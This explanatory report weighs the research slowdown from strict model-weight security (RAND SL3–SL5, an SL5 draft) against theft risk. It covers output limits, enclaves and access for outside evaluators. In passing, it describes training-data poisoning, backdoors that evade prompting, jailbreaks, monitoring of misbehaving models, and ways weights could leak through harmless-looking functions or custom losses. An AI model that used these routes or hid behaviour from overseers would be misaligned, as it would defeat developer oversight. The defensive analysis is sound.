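Strict security also slows researchers by barring software that nobody has checked. Formal verification could let them use some of it again. It proves mathematically that a program behaves correctly for every input in a defined range, whereas ordinary testing only tries examples. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for formally verified system software at their highest security level, but such proofs used to take experts years.

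Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. If such proofs became routine, a security team could approve a popular library without reviewing it for months or asking engineers to write a replacement.

The proofs cover less than a security team would need. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that particular test programs won't crash or misuse memory on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of computer. A library with such a proof could still contain code that copies the weights somewhere else, since a program can leak data without doing either.

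To rule that out, someone would have to define exactly what counts as a leak. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to deciding what to prove and describing the system accurately. They work for a verification company that could sell help with this, but the point seems right, because a proof about the wrong property wouldn't let a researcher install anything sooner.

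### Few trials with researchers

Most of these savings are still designs or goals. Thiergart and colleagues call their standard a preliminary draft and ask companies to send "implementation experience". The Task Force plans to produce working prototypes. Confidential computing has the best numbers, but they are for chips, and nobody has published similar numbers for a team of researchers.

Brundage acknowledges this, writing that "we won't know how cheap we can make it until we try". A company could run a useful and fairly simple trial by moving half of a research team to the secure system for a few months, giving both halves similar projects, and comparing how many experiments each half finished. It would also need to ask the researchers which experiments they had decided not to attempt, because those wouldn't appear in the count.

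## The view that protection is worth the lost time

Some safety researchers expect strict security to slow their own work badly and want it anyway. They consider slower research a very small sacrifice for a company whose technology could cause extreme harm. Even if a trial showed that SL5 cut a research team's output by a third, they would presumably still tell the company to adopt it.

Others want SL5 once AI makes research labour ten times as productive. Soon afterwards, they would want similar protection for algorithmic secrets and for the company's own computers, where an intruder could use the model to develop weapons without stealing it. Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a thief at that stage could gain an AI researcher that works around the clock at superhuman speed. The case for SL5 would be somewhat weaker if something like a chip shortage kept the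 extra labour from speeding up progress much.

People who think AI is already advancing too fast don't see slower research as a loss. They would say it gives society the time it needs to prepare for powerful systems and learn how to control them. They would rather slow every developer, because slowing only the most secure one could let a careless rival take the lead. They have little need to weigh the delay against the theft that strict security prevents, but anyone who values faster research does.

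### A break-even calculation

The time lost to security and the protection it provides can be compared in months of progress. If security slows research by a fraction *s*, a company loses 12*s* months of progress a year. Suppose security also lowers the yearly chance of theft by *p*, and a theft would wipe out a lead of *L* months. Security then saves *pL* months a year on average, which equals the loss when 12*s* = *pL*, or *s* = *pL*/12.

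For a company with a six-month lead, security that lowered the yearly chance of theft by 50 percentage points would be worth a slowdown of up to 25%. If it lowered the chance by only 10 points, it would be worth a slowdown of up to 5%.

| Lead lost to a thief | Break-even slowdown if *p* = 0.1 | If *p* = 0.3 | If *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 5% | 15% | 25% |
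| 12 months | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Because *p* is a reduction in risk, it depends on how well the security works as well as on how many thieves are trying. Some advocates of SL5 envisage protection that would give even a top-priority Chinese operation only a 10–20% chance of success over two years, or roughly 5–11% a year. Sceptics with a background in formal security think no measures could do this for a file that people use every day. If they are right, *p* is small against the strongest states, no matter how much research the company gives up.

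The formula also overstates the benefit of security over longer periods, because a company that slows down alone gradually loses the lead it is protecting. A company with the same six-month lead and a 50% yearly chance of theft has a one in four chance of still having its lead after two years, so its expected lead is 1.5 months. Security that stops theft completely leaves the company better off only if it loses less than 4.5 months to the slowdown over those two years, which means a slowdown below about 19%, not 25%.

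### Harms that the calculation omits

Many people who would accept a large slowdown worry mostly about thieves such as criminal groups that want help with a cyberattack. A lead of some months matters to a rival developer but not to these groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that stolen weights would carry the same risks as weights a developer publishes, potentially without any of the mitigations. A thief has no reputation or customers to lose, and can pass the model on.

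To include this harm, one could convert it into months of lost progress. If a theft would do as much damage as losing two years of progress, *L* is 24 and even *p* = 0.1 justifies a 20% slowdown. The conversion is a value judgement, and people who agree on the facts could easily choose numbers that differ by a factor of ten.

The risk of misuse is also a reason to adopt security that can't stop the strongest states. Those states' intelligence agencies don't want terrorists to have a dangerous model either, so they would probably guard a stolen copy. Security that keeps out criminals but not these states therefore still limits how many groups get the model, and it may be much less disruptive than SL5.

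The case for weight security is weaker for sabotage than for theft. A thief has to move terabytes out of the building, while a saboteur only needs to get a little data in. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. An output limit doesn't prevent this, and a company can't restrict incoming data nearly as tightly because training requires so much of it. Limiting who can access the weights should help, but a company that adopted weight security mainly to prevent sabotage would probably be disappointed.

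The calculation also counts every month equally. Dean expects a lead in AI-assisted research to compound, since the company with the better model uses it to build the next one sooner. *L* therefore understates the damage from a theft. But months lost to security compound too, so it isn't obvious whether compounding strengthens or weakens the case for protection.

### How likely a theft is

Nobody has published a good estimate of *p*. The best-known evidence is a poll taken at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, which appears in the appendix to Dean's forecast. Of the 30 participants, 27 responded to the statement that some state would "most likely" steal the weights of a frontier model from an American company before 2030. Twenty-one agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed.

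The 78% is the share of people in the room who agreed, not the probability of a theft. Someone who agreed presumably thought the chance was above 50% over about five years, or at least 13% a year if the risk is constant. Being 90% sure would imply about 37% a year. To reach the 50% a year in the table's most favourable column, someone would have to be 97% sure of a theft by 2030.

The sample was also small, and people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than most. But attackers now have better tools than the participants had access to in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Defenders can use such models too, and it's unclear who benefits more.

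According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Delaney and Acharya mention other security failures. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. In 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

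The absence of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy would try not to be noticed. In January 2025, Dean's project asked ten people at another security session how likely the US government would be to find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Their average estimate was 47%.

Prediction markets don't settle much either. In May 2026, traders on the forecasting site Manifold gave a 41% chance that a leading AI company would report such a theft before 2027, while an automated trader betting against them estimated 18%. The market uses play money, had few traders, and covers only thefts that a company admits to.

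A yearly *p* between 0.05 and 0.35 seems defensible on this evidence, if the security works. With a six-month lead, the break-even slowdown is then between 2.5% and 17.5%. So the calculation supports a very small slowdown and rules out a 50% slowdown for the sake of the lead alone, but it is inconclusive for the cases in between.

### Catching up without stealing

This argument holds only if a rival needs to steal the weights to close the gap. If the rival could download a model almost as good, it would gain little from a theft, and the company would have slowed its research to protect a very small lead.

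The gap between private models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is small. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared their hacking skills. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best private models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, where a model must get through a whole company network, it matched a private model released just under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

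Others have found similar gaps with different methods. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. The most recent and smallest estimate comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compared general ability on 3 December. It found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a private model had reached 93 days earlier.

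If open-weight models are three months behind, a thief gains at most three months over someone who waits. *L* is then 3, and the break-even slowdown at *p* = 0.1 falls to 2.5%. Even fairly light security could slow research by more than that.

Distillation helps to keep the gap small. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The companies allegedly used fake accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. The agencies thought the Chinese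 government was "likely" aware of this but didn't accuse it of ordering the distillation. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies believe that distillation lets Chinese models "continually close the technology gap" without the usual research costs. Distillation doesn't require the weights, so a company could keep them on a perfectly secure isolated network and still lose much of its lead through the answers it sells to customers. It would lose more of that lead if its methods leaked.

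### What theft would still add

Protection still has some value, even though this objection is a good one. The published gaps are between models that companies have released, and companies often keep their best models private for months first. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Delaney and Acharya argue that a country that wants to move from close follower to leader has to steal these internal models, because by the time a model is public, its developer has moved on. If a company used its best model internally for three months before releasing it, a three-month public gap would be a six-month gap in practice.

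Outsiders can't distill a model that only the company can use, and the seller can restrict access to the models it does offer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting the practice. The companies' record of blocking distillation so far isn't encouraging, but they can at least close an account, while they have no way to take back stolen weights.

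Average scores can also hide large gaps in the most dangerous skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code on the victim's computer. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July, did not turn any of them into such an attack. A thief who stole one of the stronger models would have gained an ability that no downloadable model could provide at the time.

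Even that gap may not last. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, reached step 11 on average.

Protection therefore delays the spread of the best models, probably by several months. AISI treats this delay as preparation time, in which people defending computer systems can use the best private models to fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. A theft would end that period early, perhaps without the defenders knowing. But the delay helps only if somebody uses it. If several companies and countries will have equally powerful AI within a year or so anyway, someone who accepts slower research in exchange for the delay should be able to say what will happen in that year to make the world safer.

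### Why a company may refuse a good trade

Companies are reluctant partly because, as Brundage points out, most of the harm from theft falls on outsiders, and partly because a single company can't do much to lower the overall risk. Suppose five American companies have equally good models, and the chance that a foreign state steals from at least one of them is 13% a year, the lower figure implied by the Berkeley poll. Each company's own risk is then about 3%. With a six-month lead over the foreign rival, the break-even slowdown is about 1.5% for a company acting alone and 6.5% for all five acting together. Security that slowed research by 4% would therefore benefit the country if all five companies adopted it, but it wouldn't be worthwhile for any of them alone.

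A company that tightens security alone may achieve even less than this suggests, because a thief who can't get into one company will try the next. If it accepts a 10% slowdown and an equally advanced competitor doesn't, it will be 1.2 months behind after a year. The thief can still steal the competitor's frontier model, which by then is the better of the two.

Delaney and Acharya add that some security work, such as fixing bugs in widely used open-source software, benefits the whole industry, so each company would prefer that someone else do it. They also doubt that companies will learn from a disaster in time, because good security takes so long to build that starting after a major theft may be too late.

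A common requirement would change these incentives. If all five companies had to accept the same slowdown, none would lose ground to the others, and the thief would have no easy target left. At present, a company can avoid the slowdown by leaving the security out. Under a requirement, companies would compete to make the security less disruptive, because one that cut its slowdown to 5% while the others were still at 10% would pull ahead.

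Seventeen of the 27 participants in the Berkeley workshop agreed that no AI company would voluntarily and successfully protect its weights to SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the US government helped, while five disagreed. A legal requirement wouldn't produce quick results, though. Fifteen participants disagreed that SL5 would take an entire frontier developer less than six months, even if the government made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion.

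An American requirement would also not bind foreign developers, so all five companies would lose ground to them. Extending the rule abroad would require a way to check that other countries were following it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, suggests that hardware controlling where weights can go might eventually let countries verify each other's promises about who has access to a model.

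## Which research needs direct access to the weights

How much weight security slows research depends largely on what share of experiments need direct access to the weights. In the earlier illustration, where those experiments took twice as long, research output fell by about 9% if they made up 10% of the total and by about 29% if they made up 40%. Frontier companies don't seem to have published the real share, but there is some evidence about which kinds of research need the weights. RAND's example rules are also specific enough to work out what each kind could still do.

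### From prompting to interpretability

Research with large models falls roughly into five kinds, which need very different access:

| Kind of research | What it involves | Would a restricted service be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and evaluation | Sending prompts and studying the answers | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Submitting examples and settings, while the new weights stay in place | Usually, if the company's standard training program suits the experiment |
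| Reinforcement learning | Letting the model attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the weights, over and over | For new tasks and scoring rules, yes; for new training methods, no |
| Pretraining | Running the program that first creates the weights from an enormous amount of text | No, although small trial models may not need protection |
| Interpretability | Reading the numbers inside a model while it runs, and often changing them | Only for standard measurements |

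Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, counted how often safety researchers used different kinds of access in 66 papers published since 2020 by five AI organisations or by researchers who cited those organisations' work. Almost every paper involved prompting a model. Almost 75% of the 19 alignment papers, which tried to make models behave better, also involved fine-tuning one. The 25 interpretability papers made the most use of models' internals. Five of the 15 evaluation papers relied entirely on models available through an API (a connection that lets other programs send prompts and receive answers), but none of the alignment or interpretability papers did.

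Interpretability papers, used here as a proxy for experiments that need direct access to the weights, make up 38% of the sample. By the same illustration, research output would fall by about 27%. Nine of these papers studied only open-source models, whose weights don't need protection. Counting those nine as unaffected lowers the share to 24% and the estimated loss to about 20%.

This is a very crude estimate. The papers date from before mid-2023, the sample leaves out research that only makes models more capable, and one paper may represent a single experiment or hundreds. The count also records the access researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Bucknall and Trager point out that someone can train a probe, a small program that detects a concept in a model's internal numbers, without seeing those numbers. A researcher can also switch off part of a model and watch how its answers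 change without knowing what that part contained. A company could offer both as standard services, and some interpretability research would no longer need direct access.

### Three permitted routes to the weights

At RAND's SL3, even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can easily copy it. RAND recommends three other ways to work with the weights, though a company's security team may add more or decide that some of the three are too weak.

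One option is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, a function takes in text and returns the model's answer. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests a pair of functions. The first takes an encoded piece of text and returns the results from the model's final layer. The researcher works out how those results should change and sends that to the second function, which calculates how the input should have been different. A researcher could use this to tune the model's input, but someone with a new idea for changing the weights themselves would presumably need another function and another review.

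The review has to be strict because a function that looks harmless can leak all the weights. For example, someone could copy every weight by repeatedly calling a function that returns one at a time. RAND also warns against letting people run the model with any loss function they like. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and an engineer could define a loss that equals a single weight, read the result and move on to the next. But researchers have good reasons to write their own loss functions, such as penalising a particular kind of bad behaviour during training.

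Another option is a server that runs any code a researcher sends but limits how much data it returns. This suits people who need flexibility and can summarise their results briefly.

The last option is an isolated room. Researchers can run anything on the computers inside and look at as much output as they want, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. This protects the weights because people can't memorise or write down much of a terabyte. RAND considers this option promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to expand.

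The number of people is limited too:

- 100 may run their own code on the output-limited server.
- 50 may use the isolated room.
- 20 may make copies of the weights.

If one company had all 1,000 or so employees in Dean's estimate, more than 800 of them could use only the reviewed functions.

Researchers would also lose familiar tools. According to RAND, popular software for debugging and interpretability doesn't satisfy any of the three alternatives, because it gives the user full access to the weights. Presumably some of these tools could run in the isolated room, but it is open to only 50 people.

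All of this applies at SL3, before the sharp change RAND expects at SL4. If frontier companies follow these access rules, as their SL3 rating in *Closing the AI Security Gap* implies, most of their researchers have already given up direct access to the weights, and the companies still release models quickly. If they don't, the rating is too high, and part of the slowdown that people associate with SL4 would begin at SL3.

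### What fits through an output limit

The output-limited server in RAND's example can return 400 kilobytes an hour. At about four bytes per token, that is 100,000 tokens, or most of a novel. The limit would hardly affect a researcher who wanted to read the model's text.

Interpretability researchers would quickly notice a limit of about 400 kilobytes an hour on data leaving the secure system. For every token a model reads, each layer passes on a list of numbers called an activation vector. If the vector has 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, it takes up about 33 kilobytes, and researchers could export only 12 an hour. The vectors from one layer for a 1,000-token page would total 33 megabytes and take more than three days to export. Exporting them from every layer of a 100-layer model would take most of a year.

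But the researcher may not need to take the vectors out. A simple probe can be a list of 16,384 numbers, the same size as a single vector. The researcher could send in a program to train the probe on a million vectors inside the server, and the finished probe would come out in about five minutes. The limit mostly hurts people who don't yet know what they are looking for and want to browse the raw data.

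It's hard to tell how strict RAND meant the limit to be, because its examples don't agree with each other. It describes the researchers as unable to read more than about 100 bits a second, but 400 kilobytes an hour is about 900. It also suggests giving approved researchers a quota of one gigabyte a month, which is more than three times what the server could send in that time. The differences become large over a year. For a one-terabyte model, RAND's examples work out as follows:

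| Example rule | Total output in a year | Share for each of 50 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: one server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 70 MB |
| SL3: 1% of the size of the weights a year | 10 GB | 200 MB |
| SL3: 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts | 600 GB | 12 GB |
| SL4: 5% of the size of the weights a year | 50 GB | 1 GB |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from the isolated network | 600 GB | 12 GB |

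The monthly quotas look too high to protect the weights. A compressed copy would be enough for a thief, since models still work fairly well with four bits per weight. If the original used 16 bits per weight, a four-bit copy of a one-terabyte model would take up 250 gigabytes. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could copy it out in five months, although one dishonest researcher would need more than 20 years.

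RAND recommends allowing for such tricks by treating the weights as if they were at least ten times smaller. The 1% rule would then allow one gigabyte a year in total, or 20 megabytes for each of the 50 researchers. That is 1/600 of what the monthly quotas would give them. The experts who disagreed sharply about whether output limits harm legitimate work may have done so partly because they had different limits in mind.

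### Why SL4 is harder on ordinary research

At SL3, the limit on how much data can leave the protected system applies only to researchers who run their own code, while at SL4 it applies to all output, including the model's ordinary answers. In RAND's example, the limit is 5% of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 400 tokens a second shared among all users. Eight AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each would use all of it.

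A share of one gigabyte a year per person holds about 250 million tokens of text, far more than anyone could read, but only about 30,000 activation vectors for interpretability research. SL4 also puts simple, specialised hardware between the weights and the outside world. This hardware handles only requests for answers and, if necessary, for training, so researchers could probably no longer send in their own code.

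The limit would also make reinforcement learning difficult. Suppose a training run involves a million attempts at programming tasks, each attempt 10,000 tokens long. If the programs that check the attempts run outside the protected system, that one run would send out about 40 gigabytes of text, or 80% of the year's allowance. A company would have to move the tasks and the checking programs inside the system.

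RAND's rules could allow this, because a protected system can be a single machine or a whole data centre, and the output limit applies only at its edge. To protect a whole data centre, the company would have to secure a much larger area with far more software in it. RAND also says the 5% figure needs more research. Because the limit is a percentage of the model's size, everyone would get twice as much output with a two-terabyte model as with a one-terabyte model.

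RAND's SL5 example allows 50 gigabytes of output a month. For a one-terabyte model, that is 12 times as much a year as SL4 allows, even though SL5 is the stricter level. But under SL5, several people have to review and approve each transfer out of the isolated network, and RAND wants transfers to be rare. For most researchers, approval would be a tighter limit than the monthly cap.

### Sharing a few copies

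Strict security also takes away researchers' private copies of the model. Under SL2, a company can still have untracked copies on its internal network, such as one a researcher has put on a separate server to work with. At SL3, RAND wants the weights kept in a few centrally managed places, such as one copy for training, one for research and one for customers. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy.

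One copy of a model can answer prompts from many people at once. Researchers who change the model can't share a copy as easily, because one person's changes could ruin everyone else's results. Suppose 20 researchers each need an altered model to themselves for two hours a day, and the company keeps four copies for this purpose. Each copy is then busy for ten hours a day, so some people have to work in the evening or wait until the next day. A crash or a badly planned experiment delays everyone still waiting.

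Researchers can often train a small set of extra numbers to use alongside the weights, without changing the weights themselves. Many people can then share one copy of the model, each with their own additions, which avoids some of the wait for access. This works well for a lot of fine-tuning, but not for retraining the whole model, and the additions also need secure storage.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires each weight enclave to be in a single building or site. A company may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly, and anything larger than the output limit has to be moved on encrypted physical media. The draft doesn't set that limit. At RAND's limit of 5% of the weights a year, sending a full set over a network would take 20 years, so staff would have to carry it on drives.

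A rule against long-distance connections between sites could seriously disrupt training across several sites, or even make it impossible. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative example of what might still work, in which each site does reinforcement learning separately for a day and staff then exchange the updates on physical media. They aren't sure the rule is necessary, because that depends on whether anyone can protect these connections against a leading state, and they invite other ideas. If the rule stays, a company could be forced to run its largest experiments only at a site that has enough chips on its own, and researchers would compete for time there.

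### Dividing work between the enclave and the wider network

In the SL5 draft, the weight enclave holds the systems for training, fine-tuning and interpretability, as well as those that only run a protected model to answer prompts. Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed code in the enclave. They ban interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and types the next one.

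The isolated network around the enclave has looser rules than the enclave itself. It can include secure offices in other cities, such as San Francisco, and less dangerous models can run on it. Researchers can quickly try out code that hasn't had full human review, provided it runs on a confined machine with few privileges. The experiments that a protected model writes also run on this network, while the model itself stays in the enclave. So a researcher who works through prompts, or on smaller models, could avoid most of the enclave's restrictions, but not the network's.

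Everything the model writes for those experiments still has to cross the enclave's output limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the traffic:

- Stripping out the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.
- Combining results inside the enclave and sending out only the totals.
- Sending out a general plan for an experiment, and letting a less capable model in the wider network carry it out.

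If nine-tenths of what a model writes is reasoning, removing it would let ten times as many answers through. In the reinforcement learning example, the 40 gigabytes would shrink to four. Having a weaker model carry out the plans would reduce the data further, but the experiments would probably contain more mistakes, and researchers would lose some of the benefit of the better model.

The reasoning text is also valuable to safety researchers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that reading it helps evaluators spot dangerous reasoning and tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. A company that stripped out all the reasoning would save bandwidth but lose some of its best evidence about the model.

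It could keep most of that evidence by being selective. To read 40 complete transcripts of 50,000 tokens each, a researcher would need eight megabytes, less than 1% of a one-gigabyte yearly share. A monitoring program inside the enclave could scan everything else and pass on only the suspicious parts. The risk is that people outside would see only what the program was designed to detect.

### Whether safety research would lose more

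Strict weight security may slow safety research more than capabilities research because safety research often needs the most capable model. A researcher with an idea for cheaper training can usually test it on small models first, but a small model may never show the dangerous behaviour that a safety researcher wants to study.

Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers, seven of whom brought up abilities that appear only in larger models. One gave the example of telling a model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words, then using *x* and *y* in the rest of the conversation. GPT-4 could do this easily, but the large models that anyone could download struggled with it. The researcher wondered whether it was worth studying this ability in models that don't really have it.

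However, research that needs the best model doesn't always need its weights. As Bucknall and Trager acknowledge, research on these abilities is mostly about how models behave, so prompting is often enough. The same is true of much research on monitoring and controlling AI systems, which involves giving a model a task and checking whether another system catches it misbehaving. A company with well-protected weights could let all its safety researchers prompt the newest model. If it allows only a few to, it is probably worried about something besides weight theft, such as leaks about an unreleased product or what the model itself might do.

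The interviews also took place in 2023, when open-weight models were much further behind the best private models. The gap is now roughly three to seven months, so researchers can study planning or deception in capable models without anybody's permission. But open-weight models are a poor substitute for questions about a particular new model, such as whether it is hiding something from its developer.

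Two kinds of safety research would suffer badly: interpretability on the newest model and work on new ways of training it to be safe. Capabilities research would also suffer, because pretraining and reinforcement learning need the weights too. Which field loses more may depend mostly on how the company allocates access. If only 50 people can use the isolated room, managers will have to choose between a safety researcher and someone whose work will improve the next product. Under commercial pressure, they would probably often choose the person working on the product.

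### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators already have much less access to a company's models than its employees do. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and study the model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each token, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect the model's full internal state and train it with custom loss functions.

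Evaluators can find more problems when they have more access to a model. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that normally stay hidden, and attacks on a model's internal state have revealed dangerous abilities that prompting missed completely. Prompting alone has also been unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

More access also makes a model easier to steal. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone can use token probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and might use its internal state to reconstruct some of the weights. They think companies can reduce the risk by offering deep access through an API while the weights stay on company servers, or by having evaluators work on site.

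Some of RAND's security rules would interfere with model evaluations. Its SL3 benchmark calls for blocking prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training or ask about dangerous subjects, but evaluators routinely send such prompts. At SL4, the company makes small random changes to the model's outputs, such as adding noise to the token probabilities, which would make some measurements less precise. SL4 also bars third parties from the protected system, which seems to rule out letting outside evaluators work with the weights on site. A company could make exceptions for evaluators, but each exception would need its own safeguards.

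Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) concluded in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that developers already restrict outside access because of security concerns, while evaluators lack the information they need. Their project, which Google supported, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Developers' worries about trade secrets are mixed up with their worries about theft, so better weight security wouldn't necessarily lead them to grant more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited", but expects it to matter more as evaluators reach the limits of prompting.

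Strict security could widen the gap in model access between company employees and outside researchers if companies gave scarce access to their own employees first. But it could also help close the gap, since a company that trusted its interface to protect the weights would have less reason to turn outsiders away. *Model access for third-parties* argues that closing this gap should be one of the top priorities for safety researchers outside the companies, partly because they could then direct a large amount of AI labour towards safety.

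### Moving the research inside

The best way to address worries that strict security will slow safety research is to move the work to where the weights are. RAND expects that interpretability research needing direct access will take place on the isolated network. A program there can record every activation vector without using any of the output allowance. Only the findings have to leave the network, and they are usually small.

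Research with a settled method should work well without direct access to the weights, because it can be run as a reviewed program. A company could write a program that checks every new model for signs of deception, review it once, and run it for years. Outside evaluators might even submit their own programs and receive only the results.

Exploratory research is much harder to do without direct access to the weights. An interpretability researcher may look at one layer, notice something odd and want to check the next layer a minute later. If interactive coding were banned, they would have to guess what they might want to see and write a program to collect all of it. If they guessed wrong, they would need another program, which would also have to be tested and signed.

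## How approvals and isolated environments lengthen an experiment

Even when security rules allow an experiment, they can make it take much longer. In the earlier example, a researcher wanted to stop the newest model from giving up too soon on long programming tasks. Without strict security, the experiment took about two days. The researcher prepared some examples, changed the training program, added an open-source library, fixed a crash and tested the result the next morning. Under strict security, most of those steps would need someone else's approval, and the researcher would have to do them without internet access.

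### Approving and signing the code

At many software companies, a colleague already reviews each change to a program. RAND's similar rule for SL3 requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, and nobody may be able to bypass this, for example with a command that forces a change through. If the approvers sit nearby and know the code, the rule might add only an hour or two.

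RAND also wants security staff to review every sensitive action before it happens. It warns that "this may introduce a significant delay" but doesn't estimate how long. How often researchers would face this delay depends on which actions count as sensitive, and RAND's definition includes any direct access to the weights. If a company took this literally, security staff would have to review every training run on the output-limited server, and perhaps every restart after a crash. But RAND recommends that server for flexible and spontaneous work, so it may have meant a narrower rule. Companies following the same benchmark could therefore slow their researchers by very different amounts, depending on how they interpret the definition.

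At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the weight interface, the software through which people reach the weights. Without the wait, an attacker who had broken into several employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight. Hiring more reviewers can't shorten it, but most experiments probably don't change the interface.

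The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further, requiring testing and a digital signature for all code in the weight enclave. The signature is a string of numbers computed from the code with a secret key. The AI chips check the signature and will not run the code if it has changed since it was signed.

The need for approval extends even to the small routines that do a model's arithmetic. An attacker might also combine several harmless routines to leak data, so the security team may have to approve the order in which routines run, or merge them into larger ones and check those. A researcher who found a faster way to do one calculation would then need a check on how it worked with the other routines. Thiergart and colleagues aren't yet sure such checks are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

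In the example, the job crashed after 20 minutes on a badly formatted file, and the researcher restarted it soon afterwards. In the enclave, the researcher can't log in to investigate because interactive coding is banned, so they have to work out the problem from whatever the program reported before it stopped. They might be able to correct the file quickly, but if they change the program to skip bad files, someone has to test and sign it again.

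Researchers would probably learn to test each job first on a small, unprotected model outside the enclave, where the rules for code are looser. This would have caught the bad file, but not a fault that appears only with the full-size model, such as running out of memory.

Some operations on the weights also need approval from two people, one of whom must hold the highest of the draft's five clearance levels. If only a few people have that clearance, a job may have to wait because one of them is ill or asleep. The government standard that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the approvers so that two of them can't easily conspire, but the person approving a job may then know little about it.

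Some controls cause only minor delays. From SL2 upwards, RAND asks people to use a hardware security key for sensitive work, either every time or whenever about a minute has passed since they last used it. Doing this 100 times a day, at five seconds each time, would take a researcher about eight minutes, which is annoying but less than 2% of an eight-hour day.

### Bringing in data and software

Suppose the researcher wants to use examples of persistent programming from a public website. Thiergart and colleagues would require all outside data to go first to a staging area physically separate from the company's internal systems. An automated system would screen the data there, and people would review anything it flagged or couldn't process. The rule covers anything a model might read, including test questions, code, images and video. It is meant to stop sabotage, such as text that teaches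 a model a hidden behaviour.

Screening would take little time if it worked well, but according to the draft, even the best detectors can't stop sophisticated attackers. A company that made its detector stricter would get more false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless files and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the review would take about 17 hours. The company could instead throw the flagged files away, which would hardly matter if they came from a huge collection of ordinary text.

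A detector that screens incoming data for jailbreaks would matter a lot to some safety researchers. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and researchers who study them need to bring in thousands. Almost every alarm on their data would be correct, but they would still want the data. The company would need a separate procedure for dangerous material that someone has deliberately requested.

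Getting the open-source library approved could take longer than getting the data. At SL4, RAND allows only approved applications on devices with access, and approval normally requires a thorough security review. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. Securing them or building a replacement would take "a very significant effort". RAND does allow exceptions for an important business need, and a company whose researchers all use the same platform would surely claim one.

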